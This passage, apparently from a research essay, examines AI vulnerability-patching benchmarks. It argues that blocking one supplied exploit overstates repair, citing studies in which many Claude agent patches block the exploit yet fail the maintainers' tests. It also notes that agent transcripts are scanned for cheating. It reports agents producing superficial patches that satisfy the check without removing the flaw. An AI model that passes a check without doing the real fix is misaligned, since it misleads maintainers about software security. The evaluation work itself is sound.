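A patch that removes a flaw must also block the exploit supplied for it, provided that the test works properly. The complete repairs are therefore a subset of the patches that block the exploit:

share repaired = share that block the exploit × share of those that are complete

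The last term can't exceed 1, so at most 86% of the patches in Trail of Bits' count were complete repairs. The Chrome and Spring AI patches show how that term could be well below 1. Trail of Bits itself warns that 86% is far too generous a measure of repair, as Wheeler notes.

Subtracting 26.0% from 86% does not give the share of superficial patches. The 86% figure covers only 3,067 patches, about half of the 6,080 behind the 26.0% figure. The 26.0% figure also excludes complete fixes that changed the program's behaviour, many of which would block the exploit.

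Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the gap on the same patches. Pogorelec (2026) reported on this Northwestern University research in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, on the news site Help Net Security. The researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, with 25 in C and C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. For each bug they had a proof of concept, the project's existing tests, and the tests the maintainers added with their own fix.

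They ran three Claude models in the same agent, OpenCode, with the same instructions. After each attempt, they built the program, ran the proof of concept ten times and then ran both sets of tests.

| Model | Blocked the exploit | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Exploit-blocking patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
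| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 patches blocked the exploit, but 33 of those failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests caught very little, unsurprisingly, since the project's developers wrote them before anyone knew about the flaw. The data also support the upper-bound argument, because across 734 results from the study's experiments, only one patch passed the maintainers' tests without blocking the exploit.

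If the same proportion held for Trail of Bits' patches, the 86% would fall to about 58%. This is only an illustration, because 1Password deliberately picked difficult flaws, for which the proportion could easily be worse.

However, a patch can fail the maintainers' tests and still fix the flaw. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, PHP's `range()` function could treat a value as text when it wasn't, and crash. The maintainers corrected the check that decides how to treat mixed inputs. A more defensive patch would reject any pair of inputs that aren't both text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one fails the new test because it also rejects a number paired with a numeric string, which PHP is supposed to accept. 1Password's scheme would probably class it as a complete fix with an unwanted change in behaviour.

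The 32.7% therefore includes both patches that left the cause in place and patches that removed the danger in a way the maintainers didn't want. Pogorelec emphasises the first kind, but the published rates don't separate the two.

Two other results support the idea that a single exploit is too easy a test. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, the benchmark used for AgenticRepair and MemRepair. The paper then introduces a harder benchmark that reduces the advantage of memorised fixes and checks more than the supplied input. The best agent solved 59% of its 213 tasks, Wheeler reports, and every agent failed on the same 67. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so stricter checking doesn't explain all of the drop.

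Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a more hopeful trend across 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, about 62% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were correct. With the best setups of early 2026, about 80% were. Passing patches are more often correct as models improve, but one wrong patch in five is still a lot for security work.

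### Were the missed paths unread or unused?

The 1Password study didn't vary the context window, so it can't show directly whether a larger one would have helped. The answer depends on whether the agents never read the relevant code or read it and didn't use it, as with the flaws missed in *ChainVul*.

The agents had access to the whole codebase but could not have read it all at once. Linux and Chrome each contain tens of millions of lines, which at ten tokens a line is more than a hundred times what a million-token window can hold. The agents had to choose what to open, and any code they did not open was missing from their input, just as if the researchers had withheld it.

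The reported failures include signs of both problems. 山下 describes agents that followed a wrong instruction even though their own tool calls had returned information that contradicted it, so they had the relevant facts and didn't use them. Agents also tended to overlook related code in other files, but they might never have opened those files, or might have opened them and missed the connection. The published outcome rates don't measure how often each happened.

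The agents may also have stopped looking too soon. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 a readable proof of concept for each of the 62 Go bugs, it blocked 16 more exploits but passed the maintainers' tests in only four more cases. An agent given an exploit seems to aim at blocking it, and may not check for other routes to the same flaw once that exploit fails. If so, asking the agent to search for those routes, or testing the patch on several of them, might help more than a larger context window.

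The agents' transcripts, which 1Password's software already scans for cheating, could help settle this by showing whether each agent had opened the code on the path it missed. Researchers could then rerun the failed cases with that code in the prompt and the same model, tools and window. If most of the new patches covered both paths, the agents had probably failed to find the code the first time. If they still covered only one, a larger window would be unlikely to help.
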